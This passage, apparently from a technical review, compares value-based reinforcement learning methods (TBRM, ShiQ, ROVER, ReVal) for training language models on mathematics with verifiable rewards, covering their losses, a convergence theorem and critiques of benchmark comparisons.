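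A squared loss alone does not prevent the problem. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO, whose squared loss also depends only on a gap. A common remedy is to add a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, and SVPO includes one with a weight of 5. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests, removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar worked better than adding this term.

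DVO has a separate target for each solution, so it avoids the usual form of the fall in the preferred answer's probability, but that may not be why it is more accurate. Rejection sampling also raises the probability of correct solutions directly, yet in the DVO experiments it never improved a starting model by more than one point on GSM8K or MATH. Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO with an added term for the preferred answer. That test would have shown how much of DVO's lead comes from preventing the fall.

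## TBRM: treating the model's own outputs as values

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), which Yuan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, takes the value of a prompt from the language model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities. It fits a single equation to each answer and needs neither OREO's value network nor DVO's tree search. The tradeoff is that it doesn't directly train values for partial solutions.

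### From logits to a loss

*From r to Q* showed that any language model's logits are the optimal soft action values for some reward. TBRM trains them to fit the verifier's reward. Write $z_\theta(s,a)$ for the logit of token $a$ after text $s$. Yuan and colleagues divide all values by $\beta$, so that a logit stands for $Q/\beta$ and the policy is the model's ordinary softmax:

$$v_\theta(s) = \log \sum_a e^{z_\theta(s,a)}, \qquad \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = z_\theta(s,a) - v_\theta(s).$$

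Softmax already computes the sum in $v_\theta$, so the value needs no second network. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the value of a state can change without changing the policy there.

A Bellman residual is the amount by which the Bellman equation fails to hold. For one token, it is

$$\delta_t = z_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \Big[\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + v_\theta(s_{t+1})\Big] = v_\theta(s_t) - v_\theta(s_{t+1}) + \ell_t - \frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{\beta}.$$

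The classical method, which dates from 1985, squares the residual at every step. With an outcome reward, only the last token's residual contains the reward, and all the others compare the model's estimates with one another. TBRM adds up the residuals first and then squares the total. The intermediate values cancel, as they do in the derivation of DPO, but the value at the prompt remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBRM}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v_\theta(x) + \ell_\theta(y) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

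In the A/B tree with $\beta$ = 0.5, the optimal $v_\theta(x)$ is 0.717/0.5 = 1.43. The optimal log-ratio is 0.57 for a correct answer and −1.43 for a wrong one. Adding $v_\theta(x)$ to each gives 2 and 0, the two values of $r/\beta$.

Apart from constant factors, this is DRO's loss with $\beta v_\theta(x)$ in place of the value network. Richemond and colleagues had found that sharing one network between the policy and the value made DRO perform much worse, so it was not obvious that TBRM would work.

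A TBRM model represents the values of partial solutions only implicitly. At the optimum, the value after an opening equals the value at the start plus the opening's scaled log-ratio. For A, this is 0.717 + 0.188 = 0.905. Wang and colleagues' case studies suggest that these estimates can be poor when a model has not reached the optimum.

### Training with one answer per problem

Training starts from a copy of the reference policy. At each step, the model writes an answer to every problem in a new batch, the verifier scores the answers, and one gradient update reduces the loss. TBRM has no critic, importance weights or clipping. GRPO needs several answers to each problem to form a baseline, whereas $v_\theta(x)$ provides a baseline even with a single answer.

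The update multiplies the gradient of every token in an answer by the same number, which is proportional to

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - v_\theta(x) - \ell_\theta(y).$$

When a solution that opens with A fails, TBRM therefore makes all of it less likely, including the good opening, as GRPO does. Yuan and colleagues argue that the learning procedure itself handles credit assignment. As with DPO, this is true if the model fits the totals of all solutions, but in practice TBRM can only average over the solutions it samples.

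Yuan and colleagues also consider holding $v_\theta(x)$ at its previous value while the policy changes, as Q-learning does with its targets, and give an example in which this fails. Two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the model can represent only the uniform policy and the optimal one. If training starts from the uniform policy, the loss in reward units is 1.0 for staying there and 1.7 for switching to the optimal policy, so the model never switches. If the value changes along with the policy, the optimal policy has zero loss. However, a real network can change gradually, so it would not necessarily get stuck.

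### How pairwise methods differ

Write $\delta(y)$ for the total residual of an answer, the quantity that TBRM squares. Two answers to the same prompt share $v_\theta(x)$, so it disappears from the difference between their residuals:

$$\big(\delta(y) - \delta(y')\big)^2 = \Big(\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_\theta(y') - \frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Yuan and colleagues describe pairwise methods as fitting this difference. The description is exact for Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), a 2024 method that *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) uses as a baseline. IPO has the same form but a fixed target gap of $1/(2\beta)$, half the gap that CoPG sets between a correct and a wrong answer. DPO applies a logistic loss to the gap instead of a squared loss. The squared form can also learn from two correct answers by pulling their log-ratios together.

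If $v_\theta(x)$ could be chosen separately for each prompt, TBRM with two answers per prompt would be equivalent to the squared pairwise loss. The best $v_\theta(x)$ would make the two residuals equal and opposite, and their squares would sum to exactly half the pairwise loss. The methods differ because one network supplies $v_\theta$ for all prompts, so what it learns about the difficulty of one problem can carry over to another. This lets TBRM learn from single answers, but a wrong $v_\theta(x)$ distorts the update, whereas $v_\theta(x)$ cancels out of the pairwise loss.

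### The convergence theorem

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the best policy even if a different policy, $\mu$, wrote the training answers. With high probability,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi_{\hat\theta}) \le \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{H\,C(\mu)\Big(\beta^2 \varepsilon + \frac{H^2 d}{N}\Big)}\right), \qquad C(\mu) = 1 + \max_{\theta,\,h}\, \chi^2\big(d_h^{\pi_\theta} \,\|\, d_h^{\mu}\big).$$

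Here $H$ is the maximum number of tokens, $N$ the number of answers, $d$ the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ the gap between the loss that training reached and the lowest possible loss. $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. $C(\mu)$ measures how well the data cover what the model might write. In its definition, $d_h^{\pi}$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches a particular state and takes a particular action at step $h$. The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average over the data of the squared ratio of the policy's probability to the data's, minus one. If training minimises the loss perfectly, quadrupling the number of answers halves the bound.

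The theorem assumes that some setting of the network's parameters gives the optimal soft action values exactly. It also assumes that the logits are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters, and that the answers are independent samples from $\mu$. $C(\mu)$ must also be finite, so the data must cover everything that any policy the network can represent might produce.

The proof has to bridge a gap between training and use. Training makes the squared total residual small on the data, but the quality of the learned policy depends on the average residual over other policies' answers. A lemma connects the two. For any function $f$ of a state and an action,

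$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le \Big(1 + \sum_h \chi^2\big(d_h^{\pi} \,\|\, d_h^{\mu}\big)\Big)\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The lemma accounts for switching policies with a sum of one term per step, instead of a product of probability ratios over all the steps, which can grow exponentially. Its proof treats $f$ as a reward and splits the total into a value at the start plus an advantage for each step. Each advantage averages zero given the earlier steps, so the expected squares add up with no cross terms.

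The A/B tree shows this split if $f$ is the outcome reward. The average squared reward is 0.5, of which the squared value at the start contributes 0.25, the opening steps 0.09 and the remaining steps 0.16. If the total is small on average, every step's contribution must therefore be small, and each contribution involves only one step's change of policy.

### Outcome scores and step-level signals

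Researchers have often assumed that models learn to reason better from feedback on each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reviews an experiment by Lightman and colleagues, in which people checked every step of a model's mathematical solutions. Training a scorer on these labels improved performance by about 8% over training it on final answers only.

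*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) challenges the idea that outcome scores are inherently much less informative than step-by-step scores. All three researchers also worked on TBRM, and this earlier paper contains the original version of the lemma. The proof uses the fact that what happens after a solution reaches a given state does not depend on how it got there. If the error accumulated before that state varied widely among the solutions that reach it, their total error would vary widely too. A small total error therefore limits the error both before and after every frequently visited state. The later version of the lemma has a simpler proof and improves the bound by a factor of $H^2$.

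Jia and colleagues use the lemma to turn outcome scores into step scores. They fit a reward function whose values over a solution's steps add up to the known outcome, then use those values in any algorithm that needs a reward at each step. The error shrinks in proportion to $H^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$, with a factor for step-level coverage. Learning from outcome scores therefore takes no more data than learning from step scores, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. They argue that if step feedback works better in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

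The polynomial factor could still matter, because the bound on the number of answers grows with $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For a ten-step solution, that is a factor of 1,000, although the number actually needed may be much lower.

The paper also supports using estimated advantages as step rewards. When advantages are computed under any fixed policy, maximising their total leads to the same best policy as maximising the outcome reward, because the two totals differ only by a constant. Action values lack this property because each one includes the expected reward created by earlier steps, so adding them up counts that reward repeatedly.

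These results don't measure whether a solution's reasoning is valid. Yuan and colleagues present a TBRM model's solution to an AIME problem about counting sets as an example of systematic enumeration. The solution gives the number of sets with largest element $a$ as $2^{a-1} - 1$ instead of $2^{a-1}$. A few lines later it drops the resulting correction without explanation, so the two mistakes cancel and the answer, 55, is right. A verifier that checks only final answers would give this solution full reward, and TBRM would reinforce all of it.

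### Why the guarantee does not settle practice

The lemma helps most when different solutions pass through the same state, as when two routes through a maze meet and data about one can help with the other. Once two texts differ, they never reach the same state again, because the state contains everything written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in the usual token-by-token setting, step-level coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole answers. The $\chi^2$ term for the last token then equals the one for the whole answer, so for plain text the lemma is no stronger than the standard Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to whole answers.

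The difference is large for long answers. Suppose the data policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability at every step, while another policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Where paths merge completely, the average squared ratio stays at 1.04 at every step. In text, it grows by a factor of 1.04 with each token, reaching about 50 after 100 tokens and about 10¹⁷ after 1,000.

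The best policy may be easier to cover. With 0/1 rewards, it gives each answer at most $1/p$ times the probability that the reference policy gives it, where $p$ is the reference policy's success rate. In the A/B tree, that limit is 2. But the data must also cover the policy that training produces, which may favour text that the data rarely contain.

The bound is also far too loose to predict results. With one answer per problem, Yuan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on about 97,000 answers of up to 2,048 tokens each, which makes the term $H^2 d/N$ roughly 3 × 10¹¹, while rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, which one gradient step per batch does not ensure.

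### Results on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems with integer answers. Every run had 760 steps with 128 problems each, and TBRM used $\beta$ = 0.002. On the AIME and AMC competitions, the scores average 32 answers per problem. The other benchmarks use one. The table shows percentages correct, with the number of training answers per problem in brackets:

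| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, starting model | 5.0 | 1.9 | 24.9 | 63.4 | 16.5 | 30.8 | 23.8 |
| 1.5B, PPO (1) | 11.4 | 4.5 | 46.6 | 72.2 | 26.8 | 36.0 | 32.9 |
| 1.5B, TBRM (1) | 13.2 | 5.6 | 48.6 | 72.2 | 27.2 | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| 1.5B, GRPO (4) | 13.0 | 7.1 | 49.9 | 71.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 34.6 |
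| 1.5B, TBRM (4) | 14.3 | 6.9 | 52.0 | 72.2 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| 7B, starting model | 10.6 | 2.8 | 31.6 | 67.4 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
| 7B, PPO (1) | 25.4 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
| 7B, TBRM (1) | 24.1 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 36.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| 7B, GRPO (4) | 28.9 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 7B, TBRM (4) | 30.5 | 13.1 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

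With equal numbers of answers, TBRM leads by about one point on average. It scores higher in 16 of the 24 comparisons, lower in four and ties in four. In the best-known result, the 7B model scores 30.5% on AIME 2024, against 28.9% for GRPO, a lead of about half a problem on a 30-problem exam. TBRM's learning rate was two to two and a half times that of PPO's policy, while both baselines ran close to the recommended settings of a standard software package. Tuning could plausibly account for a one-point difference.

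With the 7B model and one answer per problem, TBRM used 33% less GPU memory and 22.5% less time than PPO, mainly because it has no critic. With four answers, it needed about the same resources as GRPO, which has no critic either. One-answer TBRM ran 3.1 times as fast per step as four-answer GRPO and scored only 0.8 points lower on average with the small model and 1.3 points lower with the large one. All methods trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show how one-answer TBRM would score if given as much computing time as GRPO.

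### ShiQ: a better starting point

ShiQ, short for Shifted-Q, also treats logits as action values, but Clavier and colleagues point out that the reference model's logits are poor initial values. If every reward is zero, the reference policy is already the best policy, and training should not change it. However, the overall level of its logits in each state is arbitrary, so they generally violate the soft Bellman equation. Training would change the model to remove these violations without improving the policy.

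ShiQ solves this problem by measuring values relative to the reference model, as $\beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}})$. The change is a form of reward shaping, so the best policy stays the same, and all the values start at zero. For an outcome reward $R$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ShiQ}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(R - \beta \sum_{i \ge t} \ell_i - \beta\big(v_\theta(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

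ShiQ's loss is OREO's value loss with shifted logit values in place of the value network, and it also trains the policy. Unlike TBRM, ShiQ trains a value at every position. Its loss has no stop-gradient, so late tokens receive gradients from many more terms than early ones, an imbalance that OREO avoids.

A variant keeps only the term for the prompt, which gives TBRM's loss with $v_{\text{ref}}(x)$ subtracted from the starting value. Researchers who re-tested TBRM later criticised its uncorrected starting value.

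Clavier and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, on fixed datasets. On dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness, ShiQ matched CoPG, although CoPG trains on two answers to each prompt at once. Both scored higher on a reward model than DPO and a version of DRO without a value network. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored similarly to ShiQ but moved much further from the reference policy.

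In the dialogue experiments, removing the shift made the results worse. A one-step version failed to carry the reward back from the end of the answer, since in principle each update moves it only one token. The whole-answer variant did as well as the full loss, so training values inside the answer brought no visible benefit. OREO's whole-answer variant did worse than its token-level version, but that was on mathematics, where credit assignment may matter more.

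ShiQ's advantage appeared when rewards came during a task. In a small grid world with one reward along the way and another at the end, only ShiQ consistently collected both. It also outperformed multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG on BFCL-V3, a test of calling software functions over several turns. That experiment had only 200 examples, 40 of them for testing. None of the language-model experiments involved mathematical reasoning, and all used fixed data.

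### ROVER: values of a random policy

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that the values of a policy that picks every token at random are enough to find a correct answer. In a tree of possible texts with 0/1 rewards, a token's action value under this policy is positive if at least one continuation is correct, and zero otherwise. If these values are known exactly, always choosing the token with the highest value therefore leads to a correct answer whenever one exists within the length limit, without repeatedly improving and re-evaluating a policy.

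The same argument works for any policy that gives every token a nonzero probability, including the reference policy, whose values Q♯ learns. A uniformly random policy is much harder to evaluate by sampling than the reference policy, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it writes a particular 20-token answer with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The practical algorithm, ROVER, is therefore quite different from the theorem. It samples answers from the current model. Where TBRM uses the logits themselves as action values, ROVER uses log-ratios between the model and the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the current batch:

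$$Q(s,a) = \rho \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}, \qquad \text{target} = r - \bar{r} + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group of answers to the same problem, $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $\rho$ is a temperature, set to 1. Always choosing the best token would produce the same solution every time, so ROVER samples tokens to keep its solutions varied. He et al. also bound the loss in accuracy from sampling, but the bound is weak at this temperature. If every solution reaches one point where 1,000 possible next tokens are dead ends, the bound guarantees a success rate of only about 0.3%.

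Before the first update on a batch, every $Q$ is zero and every token in an answer has the target $r - \bar{r}$. The first update therefore pushes all tokens in an answer equally, much as GRPO would if it didn't divide by the standard deviation. The average over all possible next tokens, which comes from the random-policy theory, affects updates only once the model differs from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it is unclear how much of ROVER's performance the theorem explains.

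He et al. compared ROVER with PPO, GRPO and two other policy-based methods, DAPO and REINFORCE++. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ROVER scored 36.5% with Qwen3-4B-Base, against 35.3% for the best of the other four. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 48.4% against 41.1%. On AIME 2024, ROVER scored 30.6% with the larger model, compared with 20.8% for DAPO.

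TBRM's lead with the 8B model may partly reflect weak baselines, which gained almost nothing from the larger model. On AIME 2024, GRPO scored 16.4% with the 4B model and 16.8% with the 8B, and PPO scored slightly lower with the 8B model than with the 4B.

ROVER also produced more varied solutions. With 256 attempts at each problem, its solve rate was 16.8 percentage points higher than the best baseline's, averaged over three competitions. ROVER stayed ahead of the untrained model as the number of attempts grew, while the baselines lost their advantage. ROVER's correct answers used 6.8% more distinct strategies than GRPO's, as judged by another language model.

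## ReVal: reusing old answers, and a re-test of TBRM

TBRM's theorem allows training on answers from any source, but in their experiments Yuan and colleagues used each answer once and then discarded it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, store the answers and train on them again. Their method, ReVal, also corrects the starting value in TBRM's loss. They re-tested TBRM alongside it, and this time TBRM finished behind GRPO. (OREO came from a different group, whose first author is also named Wang.)

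### The cost of new answers

In each round of training, the model writes a batch of answers and one or more updates then change its weights. The total time is roughly

$$T_{\text{total}} \approx K_{\text{gen}}\,T_{\text{gen}} + K_{\text{update}}\,T_{\text{update}},$$

where each $K$ is a number of repetitions and each $T$ the time that one takes. If every update needs new answers, the two counts are equal. In one of the ReVal experiments, generating a batch took 36.8 seconds and an update 2.8 seconds, so at one update per batch, generation would take up 93% of the time. Extra updates on existing answers are cheap by comparison, and they pay off if the model then needs fewer batches.

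A replay buffer makes this possible by storing past answers for later updates. ReVal's buffer holds 5,120 answers and drops the oldest first. Each iteration adds 1,024 new ones, eight for each of 128 problems, so an answer stays for five iterations. Each iteration also updates the model twice, once on the new answers and once on 1,024 answers drawn at random from the buffer, so each answer contributes to two updates on average. This reuse is mild because no answer is more than a few iterations old.

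Other researchers have added replay buffers to policy-based methods. *Buffer Matters* (2026) describes DOTS, which reuses recent answers, and RePO, which mixes stored answers with new ones. The paper warns that answers from different stages of training add noise. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, find that simple replay can destabilise GRPO because the policy changes quickly. They discard answers above an age limit, favour those with large advantages, and always train on the new answers too. Their method beat GRPO and simple replay on five mathematics benchmarks, with three sizes of Qwen3. *ReFlow* (2026) sends each answer to the buffer as soon as it is complete, so that processors spend less time waiting for the longest ones. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) tests how much of a finished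 run's improvement a fresh copy of the starting model can recover from the run's stored answers alone.

Replay is therefore not unique to value-based methods. ReVal adds a loss that should remain valid for old answers without importance weights. In the DQO experiments, removing these weights from DQO's policy loss lowered its accuracy, which is a reason for caution.

### The endogenous reward

Like TBRM, ReVal treats the model's logits as action values, and it justifies this with a result about pretrained models. *From r to Q* had shown that any model's logits are optimal soft action values for some reward. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies that reward for a model trained to predict the next token. Several of these researchers later worked on ReVal.

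They use inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. One version chooses action values $Q$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \Big[Q(s_t,a_t) - \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s_t,a)}\Big]$$

over a collection of text. If $Q$ is the logits, each term is the log-probability of the next token, so this is the ordinary pretraining objective. A pretrained model has therefore already solved the inverse problem. Subtracting the value of the next state from each logit gives the "endogenous reward":

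$$\hat r(s,a) = z(s,a) - v(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - v(s'), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + v(x).$$

Two answers to the same prompt share $v(x)$, so this reward is higher for the one to which the model assigns more probability. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's endogenous reward averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models. On the mathematics questions it scored 56.7%, not far above chance, while the best trained reward model scored 62.1%.

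Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a verifier, which raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. They prove that such training can reduce the error bound from quadratic to linear in the answer's length. The proof assumes that the people who wrote the training text were acting optimally for the true reward, with some randomness. Without a penalty, the policy that maximises the endogenous reward always gives the model's most likely answer, so the training mainly makes the model favour its likely answers more strongly. A second round would bring no further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for its own endogenous reward. The main risk Li and colleagues list is that the method could reinforce the model's existing errors.

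ReVal avoids that risk by keeping the verifier, but it still has the problem that ShiQ addressed. Pretraining doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, so the value at the prompt, $v(x)$, is arbitrary.

### Correcting the starting value

ReVal adds the reference model's endogenous reward to the verifier's reward. The target for each logit becomes

$$z_\theta(s,a) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{r(s,a)}{\beta} + \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + v_{\text{ref}}(s) - v_{\text{ref}}(s')\big] + v_\theta(s').$$

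If the verifier's reward is always zero, the reference model's own logits meet this target exactly. Summing the errors over the whole answer and then squaring, as in TBRM, gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVal}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v_\theta(x) - v_{\text{ref}}(x) + \ell_\theta(y) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

ReVal's loss differs from TBRM's only in the term $-v_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Apart from a constant factor, it is the same as the loss of ShiQ's whole-answer variant. ReVal assigns credit within an answer no more precisely than TBRM does, because the values of partial solutions cancel in the sum, although Wang, Li and colleagues describe it as combining step-by-step signals with the final outcome.

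### The criticism of TBRM

The ReVal paper states that TBRM has the wrong optimum when every reward is zero. The best policy should then be the reference policy, but TBRM's loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(v_\theta(x) + \ell_\theta(y)\big)^2\big].$$

According to the paper's appendix, the log-ratio has to cancel the value, which pulls the policy away from the reference.

The algebra does not support this. For the loss to be zero, every answer must have the log-ratio $-v_\theta(x)$, so the policy must multiply all the reference probabilities by the same factor. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so that factor is 1, $v_\theta(x)$ is zero and the policy equals the reference. A model can reach this point by lowering all its logits at the prompt by the same amount, which changes no probabilities. This agrees with the proof by Yuan and colleagues that the optimal action values bring TBRM's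 loss to zero.

TBRM has a problem at the start of training, because the reference model's value at the prompt is usually not zero, which makes the loss positive before the model has anything to learn. Averaged over the model's own answers, the first update only moves the value towards zero, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero. But the policy can move as well, because it shares weights with the value and a batch contains a limited number of answers.

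An experiment in the appendix also supports this weaker criticism. When the researchers trained TBRM with every reward set to zero, the KL divergence from the reference policy had not settled at zero after about 600 steps. TBRM can therefore change a model it should leave alone. This does not show that TBRM's optimum is wrong, because training may not have reached it. The corresponding proof for ReVal likewise shows only that its loss is zero at the start.

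The harm in normal training depends on $\beta$. If the starting value were 20, it would have the same effect on the first update as misjudging the reward by 0.04 at $\beta$ = 0.002, or by 0.4 at $\beta$ = 0.02. No benchmark experiment in the paper measures the benefit of the correction alone, since ReVal also adds the buffer.

One test removed the starting value, leaving only the log-ratio and the reward. With each problem's average reward subtracted, training was unstable at $\beta$ = 0.02 and stable only at 0.2, while ReVal remained stable at 0.02. The size of the targets may explain the difference. If half the answers to a problem are correct, a correct one gets a reward of +0.5 and, at $\beta$ = 0.02, a target log-ratio of 25, which would require its probability to grow by a factor of 7 × 10¹⁰. In ReVal, the value at the prompt can account for most of that target.

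### Results on mathematics

Wang, Li and colleagues trained two models for 650 iterations on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B writes long solutions of about 5,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes short ones of about 600. The scores are percentages correct, averaged over 16 answers per problem. The last column also includes the science questions of GPQA:

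| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average, mathematics | Average, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, starting model | 19.8 | 20.0 | 50.7 | 76.3 | 22.9 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, GRPO | 29.4 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 82.6 | 27.6 | 46.3 | 45.9 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, TBRM | 26.9 | 22.1 | 65.1 | 81.3 | 28.8 | 44.6 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
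| DeepSeek 1.5B, ReVal | 32.1 | 23.8 | 68.6 | 84.6 | 30.3 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 7B, starting model | 19.0 | 6.9 | 43.6 | 60.1 | 10.9 | 26.3 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 34.8 | 12.3 | 59.4 | 74.0 | 30.8 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 7B, TBRM | 30.8 | 10.0 | 58.3 | 74.4 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 7B, ReVal | 34.0 | 13.3 | 60.2 | 75.2 | 30.7 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 39.6 |

ReVal beats TBRM in all twelve mathematics comparisons and GRPO in nine. On mathematics alone, its average lead over GRPO is 1.8 points with the DeepSeek model and 0.7 with Qwen. The Qwen lead is too small to mean much. The researchers tested on at most 100 problems from each benchmark, so one point on a benchmark is at most one problem's worth of answers.

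ReVal also made two updates per iteration. If GRPO and TBRM made one, as the paper's description of on-policy training implies, ReVal had twice as many updates on the same number of new answers. A replay buffer is meant to allow these extra updates, but the comparison would then not show how much of ReVal's lead comes from them and how much from its loss. With Qwen, ReVal also needed periodic resets of the reference policy and a different reward for wrong answers.

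### Why TBRM's lead over GRPO disappeared

Yuan and colleagues had found TBRM 1.3 points ahead of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. In the re-test, it was 1.6 points behind on the same six. The two experiments differed in many ways:

| Setting | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | about 17,400 competition problems | DeepScaleR |
| Answers per problem | 1 or 4 | 8 |
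| Length limit | 2,048 tokens | about 8,000 tokens |
| Training steps | 760 | 650 |
| TBRM's learning rate | 2 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| TBRM's β | 0.002 | not stated |
| GRPO's KL penalty | 0.001 | none |

Tuning is the most likely explanation. The researchers ran TBRM at half its original learning rate or less, while they improved GRPO by dropping the KL penalty, widening the clipping range for increases in probability, and correcting for differences between the program that generates text and the one that updates the model. On AIME 2024, TBRM scored 30.5% in the original test and 30.8% in the re-test, but GRPO rose from 28.9% to 34.8%. This suggests that the result changed more because GRPO improved than because TBRM got worse. The comparison is rough, though, because the untrained model scored 19.0% in one test and 10.6% in the other.

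The longer length limit probably matters little for Qwen, whose solutions average about 600 tokens. It could matter more for the DeepSeek model, because TBRM's log-ratio gets noisier as it adds up over thousands of tokens. Having eight answers per problem may also have helped GRPO, but TBRM benefits from extra answers too. In the original test, going from one to four answers per problem raised TBRM's average on Qwen by 2.5 points.

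Each group's method came first in the group's own experiments, by one or two points. The two tests suggest that TBRM and GRPO perform about equally well and that which one scores higher depends on the settings.

### How much time reuse saves

The most striking speed-ups come from training on a single problem. Wang, Li and colleagues trained separately on three problems, which the model had solved in 10%, 40% and 68% of 1,024 attempts, with up to eight updates per batch. To reach a score of 95%, GRPO needed 3.6, 4.1 and 5.2 times as many steps as ReVal, respectively. On the hardest problem, ReVal took 9 steps and GRPO took 33.

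GRPO made only one update per batch in this test, although its clipping rule is designed to allow several. More updates would have made the comparison fairer. A model can also learn a single problem by memorising a solution. The paper says that reuse helps more on harder problems. It did save more steps on them, but the proportional saving was smallest on the hardest problem.

The saving was much smaller on the full dataset. With one answer per problem, the DeepSeek model needed an average of 470 batches to reach its best performance with ReVal and 580 with GRPO. Training took 6.2 hours with ReVal and 7.5 with GRPO. These totals don't quite match the times reported for each part. At 36.8 seconds per batch plus 2.8 seconds per update, ReVal's 470 batches with eight updates each would take 7.7 hours, and GRPO's 580 batches with one update each would take 6.4. With two updates per batch, ReVal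 would take 5.5 hours, 13% less than GRPO.

GRPO is also a weak baseline in this setting, because its usual advantage is zero when a group has only one answer. The paper does not explain what replaced that advantage.

### Resetting the reference policy

With Qwen, ReVal stopped improving after about 200 steps. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the log-ratio, which grows as the model moves away from the reference policy and makes the updates smaller. They therefore replaced the reference policy with the current model at regular intervals, which resets the log-ratio to zero. An interval of 200 steps worked better than 50 or 400. With an interval of 400, the scores rose noticeably around step 400.

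Each reset weakens the original penalty. In the A/B tree with $\beta$ = 0.5, the best policy is right 88% of the time. If that policy became the new reference, the new best policy would be right 98% of the time, the same as if $\beta$ had been halved from the start. Training with repeated resets therefore no longer solves the problem for which the theory guarantees an optimum. It is also closer to the GRPO runs, which had no KL penalty.

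Training probably plateaued well short of the model's optimum. At the $\beta$ of 0.02 that ReVal used for Qwen, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are $e^{50}$ times the reference policy's, so it would almost never fail on a training problem that the reference policy sometimes solves.

$\beta$ also mattered a great deal. At 0.2, the model stayed close to the reference policy, but at 0.002 it drifted far away and training eventually collapsed. Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless chose 0.002 for the DeepSeek model, reasoning that longer answers accumulate larger log-ratios. Yuan and colleagues had also used 0.002 for TBRM on the same Qwen model, at a higher learning rate, and trained it successfully for 760 steps. The resets may partly explain this difference, because they repeatedly remove the penalty that would otherwise limit the model's drift.

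### Learning from wrong answers

ReVal's squared loss can also fail to learn from mistakes. For a wrong answer with a reward of 0, the update is proportional to

$$-\big(v_\theta(x) - v_{\text{ref}}(x) + \ell_\theta(y)\big).$$

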